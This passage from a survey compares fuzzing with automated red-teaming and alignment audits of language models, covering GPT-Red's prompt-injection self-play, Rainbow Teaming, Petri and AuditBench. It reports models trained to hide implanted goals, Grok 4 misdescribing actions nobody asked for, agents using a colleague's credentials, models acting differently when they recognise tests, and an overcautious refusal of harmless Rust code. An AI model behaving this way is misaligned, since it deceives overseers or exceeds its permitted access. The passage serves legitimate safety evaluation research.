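| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted which fuzzer would find the most bugs in new programs better than bug counts did, because bugs are so rare that luck strongly affects the count. On Magma, the two measures predicted the bug rankings about equally well.

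The results are weaker evidence about bugs that every fuzzer misses. Magma consists of bugs that people had already found, and the FuzzBench data includes only programs in which at least 30% of the fuzzers found a bug. Coverage might predict how well a fuzzer finds these bugs but be a poor guide to how well it finds bugs that remain undetected after years of fuzzing.

Coverage records that a line ran, but many bugs depend on the values in memory at the time. GitHub gives an example of a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without finding anything. The function divides by zero and fails when one number in the request is exactly 4,312. In Hazimeh's experiments, every fuzzer reached the code containing one bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library, within ten seconds, but triggering the bug took up to 20 hours on average.

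The order of events matters too. If a program's plugins change shared settings, running them in a different order can leave the program in a different state without reaching any new code, so a fuzzer that relies on coverage won't keep the input. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) describes this problem in JavaScript engines. An input that is close to causing a crash, perhaps because it makes a function call itself very many times, may add no coverage, so the fuzzer discards it. Relying on coverage also leads fuzzers to keep inputs that do nothing new. Hazimeh estimates that on programs with complicated internal states, fuzzers guided only by coverage could spend over 80% of their time duplicating their own work.

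Measures designed for a particular program can do better. *GraphFuzz* (2025) tested libraries of graph algorithms, which solve problems such as finding the shortest route through a network. Code coverage soon stopped rising, so the researchers guided the fuzzer with signals from the algorithms. With these signals, the fuzzer found the same six bugs much sooner, and a longer run found six more that nobody had known about. But choosing the signals required a good enough understanding of the algorithms.

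### Directed fuzzing

A tester who suspects a particular piece of code can use directed fuzzing, which concentrates on reaching and testing chosen locations. *HF-DGF* (2025) lists recently changed code and security patches as typical targets. According to *ISC4DGF* (2024), AFLGo was the first directed fuzzer of this kind. It estimates how far each input gets from the target and spends more effort on the inputs that come closest.

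The input closest to the target isn't always the most promising. It may be only one branch away, but that branch might require a condition that almost no input meets. *AFLGopher* (2025) found that predicting how feasible each branch is helped its fuzzer reach targets and expose bugs faster than other directed fuzzers.

Directed fuzzing is similar to Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing, but automated, and it too can miss failures in code that nobody suspects. The GitHub researcher directs the fuzzer less strongly. He picks variables that an attacker could control and makes the fuzzer treat new ranges of their values as new code. This could have caught the division by zero, but only if he had picked that variable.

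### Flaws that years of fuzzing had missed

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. In each run, the researchers gave the model a program and its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it could demonstrate a vulnerability or gave up.

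One of the flaws had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The failure occurs only when a video frame has an enormous number of separate sections, and frames in ordinary videos have a handful. The faulty line also runs on ordinary videos, where it does no harm, so a fuzzer can run it repeatedly without triggering the failure. Someone reading the code, however, can notice that one counter can hold larger numbers than another.

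Another flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. It depended on two mistakes, one usually harmless and the other normally impossible to reach. Finding it required reasoning about how the two mistakes could combine.

Each run searched in depth, but Anthropic also did many runs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic assigned runs to different files to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. It first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and started with the highest-rated files. This resembles the two-stage search described earlier, except that the first stage relied on reading instead of testing.

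Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because sanitizers, which are also used in fuzzing, can easily confirm them. They sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model had found in its Firefox browser, and all were real. Subtle logic errors are harder to confirm, so the list of discoveries probably understates how many the software contains.

It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had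 showcased, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large project.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

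Anthropic's own tests suggest some improvement. Anthropic gave several models one run on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, while two earlier models caused at most about 275 each. Each model had the same number of runs, but the runs may not have cost the same.

Epoch AI's doubts are about Mythos Preview's lead over other AI models, and they don't undermine the case that reading code finds flaws that fuzzing misses. That case is stronger if earlier models could do it too. Böhme and Falk's rule describes what happens when a tester runs more of the same fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, pointed out in response to their paper that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better methods can cut the effort by orders of magnitude. A flaw that one random input in a trillion would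 trigger may be fairly easy to find by reading the code.

Even so, Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview found no entirely new classes of vulnerability in its software. The model found new examples of failures that security researchers already understood.

### What carries over to AI models

Searches for failures in AI models probably have similarly diminishing returns. Some failures occur in every other conversation and others once in a billion, so sending more prompts from the same generator will mostly find the common ones again. This repetition is useful after an update, when a developer wants to check quickly that old failures haven't returned. Changing the generator is likely to reveal more new failures than running it for longer.

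Fuzzing's other advantages are harder to reproduce. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice doesn't crash, so someone has to pay for a judge to read its answers, and the judge will make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million responses that include one real failure. GraphFuzz finds bugs that don't cause crashes by comparing the answers of different programs that solve the same problem. But two chatbots can give different answers to the same question without either being wrong.

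Language models also have no agreed equivalent of a program's branches. A typical model runs largely the same code whether it is writing a poem or explaining how to make a poison, so code coverage reaches its maximum almost immediately. Testers therefore have to measure coverage of something else, such as topics or styles of attack. That measure may leave out the area that contains a serious failure, as the Poppler developers' coverage figure left out the library with the critical flaw.

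Random outputs make it harder to confirm a failure and to build on it. If a prompt elicits a failure 1% of the time, a tester who sees it fail once and reruns it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no further failure. A fuzzer that decides which inputs to keep after running each one once would therefore keep some by luck and discard some promising ones. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs as "flaky", meaning that the same input didn't reliably reproduce them. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others.

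The method that found the FFmpeg flaw is also hard to apply to AI models, because it depended on source code. An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, which nobody can yet read as a programmer reads code. Investigating how the model was trained is sometimes a partial substitute. OpenAI found the source of ChatGPT's goblins this way, but only after people had noticed them.

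## How automated red-teaming chooses its tests and what it leaves out

If changing the generator reveals more new failures than running it longer, how the generator picks its tests matters. Automated red-teaming tools range from a language model that writes a list of questions to one that a company has trained as an attacker. They divide effort between breadth and depth differently, but almost all need someone to describe the failures in advance.

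### Asking a language model for questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. They gave Gopher itself the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and had it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

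This search is almost all breadth, because each question gets a single answer. It can uncover unknown triggers, since nobody has to think of the questions, but not unknown kinds of failure, because the classifier detects only offensive text. Perez and colleagues also found that the chatbot leaked training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own, though they had to decide to look for each problem.

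The results also depend on what the generator tends to write about. Suppose only one question in 100,000 concerns a certain topic, and the chatbot fails on 3.7% of those. The 500,000 questions would include about five on that topic, and the chatbot would have an 83% chance of passing all five. Perez and colleagues recommend examining small groups of failures as carefully as large ones, because a topic that is rare in the tests may be common in real use.

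The researchers also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for questions that drew offensive answers. The most successful version got such an answer more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "What would you do if you were invisible?" Ten thousand questions from this version would produce over 4,000 offensive answers but perhaps only a handful of failure modes. A stronger penalty for straying from the original model's writing kept the questions more varied but made them less likely to draw offensive answers.

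### Lists and grids of categories

A tester can counter a generator's habits by listing categories of risk and requiring tests for each. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six categories, including data theft, misuse of tools and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The researchers point out that a method can score well on a raw count of discoveries by finding many variants of the same jailbreak. Their search therefore also had to reach a minimum level of coverage, defined as the share of categories with at least one clear failure.

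The search found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, across all six categories. Human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. But one failure per category would be enough for full coverage, and a failure outside the six categories wouldn't count.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid instead of a list. One side has ten categories of risk, such as self-harm, and the other has ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

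1. It picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell.
3. If the new wording is too close to the old, the search discards it.
4. The target model answers the new prompt. A judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the cell keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe answer.

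After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% worked against two other models. Moving prompts between cells helped, because an attack that works for one category often works for another after small changes. The search did worse when it improved each cell separately or wrote every prompt from scratch.

The grid provides breadth, and depth comes from repeated attempts to improve each cell, about 20 on average. The generator can't skip a category, because the search chooses the cell before the generator writes a prompt. But each cell holds only one prompt. If three separate failure modes belong in the same cell, the finished grid shows one of them, and a new discovery can replace an old one. The 92% is the share of cells that contain a working prompt, and it could be a poor guide to how many failure modes the model has. Like a plain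 list, the grid helps find unknown triggers for kinds of harm that someone has already named.

### How testers measure novelty

Other tools reward a generator for writing prompts that differ from earlier ones. A common measure, Self-BLEU, is the overlap in words or short phrases between a prompt and the others in a set. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which describes a red-teaming tool built around different personas, measures the overlap in single words and subtracts it from 1 to get a diversity score. The table uses this idea to compare two new requests with the earlier one, "Write a macro that deletes old rows from my sheet".

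| New request | Words shared | Diversity score | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you code something to clear outdated entries in this workbook" | 0 of 11 | 1.0 | The user loses data, as before |
| "Write a macro that emails old rows from my sheet" | 9 of 10 | 0.1 | The macro sends private data to the wrong person |

Rewording the old request therefore earns the generator a higher score, even though the other request is more likely to reveal a new failure mode.

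*TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a measure of similarity in meaning. A separate model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The attacker loses reward if a new prompt's embedding is close to those of its earlier successes. Changing a few words is less likely to avoid the penalty, but changing the subject may be enough. For example, a model could make the same careless deletion in a spreadsheet, a guest list or a photo library, and the three requests could have quite different embeddings. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly objects that varied embeddings don't necessarily mean varied styles of attack or categories of risk.

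These measures compare prompts, but testers want to know whether the failures differ. Li and colleagues test for unseen failures by comparing the failures themselves, which is much harder to automate.

### Generating over 300,000 conflicts between values

Companies write public or internal "model specs" that set out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations that these documents handle badly. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation, that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, they asked language models to write a user request that brought the two values into conflict, plus two versions of it, one leaning heavily towards each value. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's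 board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

This search is very broad, but it samples less than 3% of the almost 5.5 million pairs that 3,307 values can form. It produced more than 410,000 usable requests. Zhang and colleagues then used embeddings to select about 300,000 that were far enough apart to draw different behaviour from a model.

Even these overlap. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, both users are parents considering a startup job with 70- to 80-hour weeks. Both have a struggling spouse, a father who was always at work and a child who wants a soccer coach. The main differences are the children's ages and the exact role. The researchers estimate that at least 150,000 requests concern different topics or express different opinions on similar ones, so the number of clearly distinct tests may be nearer a third of the original total.

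The scenarios came from three generators because each had its own style and tended towards certain topics. But with all three, safety measures blocked many attempts to write high-risk scenarios, so the collection contains too few about dangerous biology and chemistry, two of the areas where a failure could do the most harm.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A judge scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value divided the models more. They found a meaningful difference between at least two models on more than 220,000 requests, and a much wider split on more than 70,000.

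Strong disagreement among five OpenAI models was a good sign that their answers might break OpenAI's published spec. Judges flagged the answers of all five models as breaking or possibly breaking the spec in 5.1% of 1,000 requests with strong disagreement, compared with 1.1% of 1,000 requests chosen at random. Some of these cases exposed conflicts in the spec itself. For example, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts risky information that a well-meaning researcher might need.

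Looking for cases where models disagree has some chance of finding unknown kinds of failure, because nobody has to describe the failure first. This method flagged two models that told an undecided voter whom to vote for, and others that refused a harmless programming request because it mentioned "unsafe" code, a standard feature of the Rust language.

The method is less useful when every model fails in the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that these refusals violated the spec, but they needed a separate compliance check to find them. The scores also cover only the two values in each pair, so a verbal habit like ChatGPT's goblins would probably go unnoticed.

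### Training a model to attack

Training an attacker usually adds depth, because the attacker learns to keep working on one goal. Training also risks the narrowness that Perez and colleagues saw with "invisible". In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker trained with an ordinary content-safety classifier may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can recognise other problems. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

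Padmakumar and colleagues instead gave their attacker model a goal in plain language. A larger model wrote specific examples of the goal and a guide for scoring the answers. The researchers trained the attacker on one set of goals and tested it on others not used in training, where it succeeded more often than the same model without this training. A tester could therefore start looking for a new failure without building a new attacker, but would still have to think of the failure first.

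OpenAI has done this kind of training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that mainly looks for prompt injections. A prompt injection is text in an email, web page or other material that gets an AI agent reading it to follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, having it compete against several defender models that learned alongside it. In each round, GPT-Red received a defender's task, a harmful goal and a place to insert text, and it could try out drafts on the defender before submitting one. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, while the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the original task.

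In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders with different strengths gave it an incentive to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

GPT-Red's skill carried over to unfamiliar scenarios. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a public competition that were unlike those in its training and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded more often. They also tested it on ten data-theft tasks that it had not trained on. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built GPT-Red from, did about as well on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress.

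In all of these tests, people had already chosen the setting and the goal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that human testers may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red's attacks, which OpenAI also used to train GPT-5.6, are strong evidence about unknown triggers in the settings it is given, but they provide little evidence about settings or kinds of failure that nobody has used it to test.

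### Following up the weakest categories

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system that automates a form of two-stage search. CART tests each of 12 risk categories once, then spends more of its budget on those that produce failures. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1)

and tests the category with the highest number. The draws tend to be higher for categories with more failures, and vary more for categories with few tests.

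Suppose one category has failed 10 of its 20 tests. The number drawn for a category that has passed its only test will still be higher about 26% of the time, so that category soon gets more tests. For a category that has passed all 20 of its tests, the number drawn will be higher less than once in 10,000 times. Yet a category in which 1% of tests fail has an 82% chance of passing 20 in a row. The rule is efficient at pursuing common failures but can effectively stop testing a category whose failures are rare. At every fourth test, CART also uses a collection of stored benchmark cases, which may bring some neglected categories back.

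To reduce repetition, CART prompts the generator to vary details such as the language, the subject and the user's role. The researchers compared CART with sending the stored benchmark prompts unchanged. The results differed most for AI agents that use tools, where the unchanged prompts produced almost no failures and CART found a substantial number in all seven models. However, the category in which an agent encounters a malicious tool received the most tests and produced the most failures, so many of the extra failures may be repeats of a few failure modes.

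In another experiment, seven models took turns as generator and judge while the target stayed the same. On average, the target failed 13% of the tests written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% of those written by GPT-5.5. The choice of generator accounted for 74% of the variation in the results, and the choice of judge for 6%. The same target could therefore look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on which model wrote the tests.

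### Abstractive red-teaming

A fixed set of questions can miss rare failures, and optimizing a single prompt may produce wording that no ordinary user would type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of ordinary requests that often lead to bad answers. The search generates these categories itself, in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

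To build the search, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million user requests from public datasets. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each request, such as its topic, tone and format. They used these lists to train two small models. One, the category generator, combines attributes into categories that resemble real requests. The other, the query generator, writes realistic requests that fit a given category.

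The researchers took 12 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as that the assistant should not be sexist or encourage illegal behaviour. For each principle, they trained a scoring model on pairs of examples, with a label for which one violated the principle more. To score a category, the query generator writes 16 requests, the target model answers them, and the search takes the average:

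score = (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>16</sub>) / 16

where *r<sub>i</sub>* measures how badly the answer to request *i* violates the principle.

Without further limits, the search often found users openly trying to provoke the model, so Rahn and colleagues added an optional filter that gives the lowest possible score to requests that ask for bad behaviour too directly.

Category-Level RL, one of two methods tried for finding high-scoring categories, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the category generator. It leaves the query generator unchanged so that the requests stay natural and varied. It rewards each category for its single worst answer, because this led to categories whose answers were also worse on average.

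Query-Category Iteration keeps a pool of the five worst request-and-answer pairs found so far and repeats three steps:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what the five requests have in common, and this description becomes a new category.
2. The search tries requests that match only some of the new category's attributes, along with requests from random categories.
3. It adds the results to the pool and again keeps only the five worst.

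Testing subsets of the attributes helps show which ones cause the violation. A single search of this kind quickly narrows to one area, so the researchers ran 15 at once.

They compared both algorithms with picking categories at random, allowing each method 102,400 requests to the target model. They tested all 12 principles on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three of them on four models. Both algorithms beat random sampling every time. For two of the models, the table gives the average score of the best category each method found. Higher scores mean worse violations.

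| Principle | Target model | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| AI supremacy | GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Illegal activity | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
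| Religious discrimination | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Query-Category Iteration reached high scores with fewer requests, while Category-Level RL often finished slightly higher. The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within one principle, so they don't show how many more violations the algorithms found. Rahn and colleagues also measured these scores without the filter. The comparison therefore doesn't show by how much the algorithms beat random sampling at finding bad answers to innocent requests.

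The best evidence on innocent requests is the examples, which come from seven models:

- When users asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the future, it often answered that AI would rule or eliminate humanity. Rahn and colleagues found this much more likely if the request was in Chinese and asked for a list in order.
- GPT-4.1-Mini included improvised weapons and lockpicks in lists of useful items for surviving prison.
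- Claude Opus 4.1 suggested felonies, such as helping to stage accidents for insurance fraud, when users wanted short business ideas for the "grey market" in cars, which is unofficial but legal.
- Claude Sonnet 4 offered sexist stereotypes as funny names for women's courses. In an essay about the Spring Festival, it reminisced about its childhood in China.

Few testers would think of combining a topic, a language and a list format, so the method is good at finding unknown triggers. It lies between breadth and depth because each category covers a huge number of possible requests, but the search keeps returning to promising categories and refining them. Using sixteen different requests also makes a high score less likely to come from one unlucky phrase. A large service handles so many requests that even a category few of them fit can lead to many bad answers.

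The method is much weaker at finding failures of unknown kinds or in unknown settings. Rahn and colleagues chose the 12 principles before the search began, and a chatbot that keeps mentioning goblins breaks none of them. The generators also learned only from the opening messages of past conversations, so they are unlikely to produce a failure that develops over twenty turns, or one that depends on a use of the model that didn't exist when people wrote those messages.

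## Broad sweeps and deep investigations in alignment audits

An alignment audit is more open-ended than most automated red-teaming, which starts from a list of harms or principles. Auditors look for any tendencies in a model that its developers would not want, such as flattering users, pursuing a hidden goal or behaving well only during training. They can read thousands of conversations without learning how much they have missed, because nobody has a list of the model's real faults.

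### Auditing games

An auditing game gets round this by having one team deliberately implant a faulty behaviour in a model. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is investigate the model and name what they think is wrong, and the first team checks their answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a game that Anthropic researchers held with four human teams, three of which found the hidden goal.

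People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to produce meaningful statistics. An AI agent can play the same game hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents that Bricken, Wang and colleagues had built at Anthropic and tested on models with implanted behaviours.

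### Anthropic's three agents

The investigator agent searches in depth. It can chat with the target model, search the target's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools to look inside the model. In one run these tools led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the target suggested packing bottled water.

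The agent played the same game as the human teams. The target had learned from invented documents that the scoring systems used in training had more than 50 biases, and its hidden goal was to exploit them. Boyer (2025), in reading group notes on the work, gives the examples of always preferring recipes with chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. To win, the agent had to find both these oddities and their cause.

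A single investigator solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, much as some of the human bug hunters had spent days on one component. Bricken and colleagues raised the success rate to 42% by running many investigators in parallel and having another agent combine their findings. This made the search broader while keeping each run deep, because different runs could pursue different hypotheses.

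According to Boyer, the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports, and a single investigation took three to eight hours. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, which is well above the pooled result. The runs may have tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining agent may often have failed to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

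The 42% figure may also be too optimistic. Bricken and colleagues used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it. They also found that training-data search and interpretability tools were key to winning, and outside testers of a commercial model usually have neither.

The breadth-first agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target, each starting from a seed instruction. It can write the target's standing instructions, supply the first words of an answer, invent tools for the target to use, and rewind a conversation to try something else. In the run Boyer describes, the agent tried each of 255 seed instructions twice, and a filter then kept the 60 most concerning conversations. The agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but people still had to read its transcripts.

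The filter discards about 450 of the 510 conversations, which makes the reading manageable, but it would probably miss a habit that looks harmless in any one conversation, like ChatGPT's goblins. The test was also easier than it sounds because the researchers had implanted the ten behaviours by writing them into the target's standing instructions, which the agent sometimes used to uncover them. A fault that came from training would not appear in those instructions.

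The third agent, the evaluation agent, gets a description of one behaviour, then plans, writes and runs a test for it and analyses the results. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved three behaviours: subtle self-promotion, writing code that only passes the given tests, and deliberately doing poor research. Boyer notes that giving the agent an example of the behaviour made its tests worse, possibly because the agent stayed too close to the example.

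| Agent | What it has to start with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | No description of the fault | Find a hidden goal and its cause | 13% of single runs, 42% with pooling |
| Breadth-first agent | Seed instructions, but no description of the fault | Produce conversations that show the fault | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Evaluation agent | A description of the fault | Build a test that detects it | 88% of runs |

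The agents had different tasks, so these figures don't show that breadth works better than depth. The investigator's game was harder than spotting a behaviour written into a model's instructions, and the evaluation agent didn't have to discover anything. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, the investigator also found seven behaviours when it tried the same ten as the breadth-first agent. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Boyer's notes list only chat tools for the investigator on this task, and 50 runs for each behaviour.

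### How Petri turns a seed instruction into a test

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for broad audits, arguing that models have far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand. An audit goes through these steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction. It might ask for a situation in which the target comes across private information that would clear someone of blame.
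2. A language model, called the auditor, turns the seed into a scenario. It invents the details, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools that the target uses.
3. The target replies, and the auditor decides what to do next. It can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. A separate judge model reads the transcript and scores it for various kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user.

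Rollback lets the auditor explore each scenario in some depth. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) turned rollback off to simplify its measurements, so each audit was one conversation of at most 30 auditor turns.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts for each target. This covers many situations but tests each one only twice. If a seed would produce a failure in a fifth of conversations, there is a 64% chance that neither of its two transcripts would show it.

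Anthropic's researchers spend most of their seed-writing time on brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. They try drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and drop the drafts that seem unlikely to be informative. The auditor can still surprise them because it invents the details and reacts to the target's behaviour, but people choose most of the situations it explores. Anthropic cautions that a model's absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could bring out each behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary".

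The scores can still help people find transcripts worth reading. xAI's Grok 4, for example, scored high for deceiving users. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model often took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. The score alone would not have shown that the two behaviours went together.

A low score is harder to interpret. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, partly because many models can recognise a test and behave differently. Several models then acted less on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, so some models had missed or ignored them.

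Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, ran into the same problem with a method based on Petri. They took the first part of 100 real coding sessions and had an auditor continue each one towards a chosen situation. In one situation, the target's own password or access token stopped working, and a colleague's was in a nearby file. The three models they tested used the colleague's in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. But in some sessions the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential, so those sessions don't show what the target would have done if it had found it.

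Giving the auditor more information doesn't reliably help. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested Petri with an auditor that also had a software project's code or transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. Access to the code sometimes reduced how much misbehaviour the auditor elicited, and the transcripts had no convincing benefit.

Petri 3, the current major version, lets testers change the auditor and the target software separately. Anthropic has handed the project to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, to make it independent of any AI developer. An add-on called *Dish* runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, with its usual instructions and tools, so the auditor only has to play the user.

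### How Bloom tests one behaviour

Petri 3 also works with Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025 for studying a single behaviour. The tester describes the behaviour, such as political bias, and chooses the test settings. Bloom then writes varied scenarios, holds the conversations and scores them. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* recommends reporting the full settings with any result, because different settings produce different tests.

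Bloom is deep in that it concentrates on one hypothesis, though it tests that hypothesis in many situations. It can show whether a behaviour that Petri found once was a fluke or happens regularly. If a behaviour occurs a fifth of the time, it is almost certain to show up in 100 scenarios. But someone must name the behaviour before Bloom can test for it, so Bloom is useful for an unknown kind of failure only after a person or another method has noticed something odd.

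### AuditBench and the use of evidence

Anthropic's first tests used only a few faulty models, which made it hard to tell which tools helped in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering four versions of each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours included flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, and growing steadily more excitable during a conversation.

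The versions differed in how the researchers implanted the behaviour and how they trained the model to conceal it. Half the models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it. Before concealment training, the document-trained models admitted to their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models did so for about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method, which also penalised confessions, cut these rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

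The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written about 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the implanted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each audited model with each set, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

Three of the tools use a language model in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes what a user might say next. With text completion, the target continues a piece of text outside the chat format. Each of these tools also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them on the target and gives the agent the results. The table shows some of the success rates, averaged over all 56 models.

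| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| A setting meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The plain tools made almost no difference, while the scaffolded versions helped a lot. The scaffold mainly added breadth by trying many prompts that the agent would not have tried by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

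User sampling was especially good at finding one hidden trigger. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and the agent using ordinary chat rarely noticed. When the scaffolded tool had the target write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they were Anthropic researchers. This broad sample suggested the hypothesis, which the agent confirmed with a short, focused investigation comparing how the target treated staff from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

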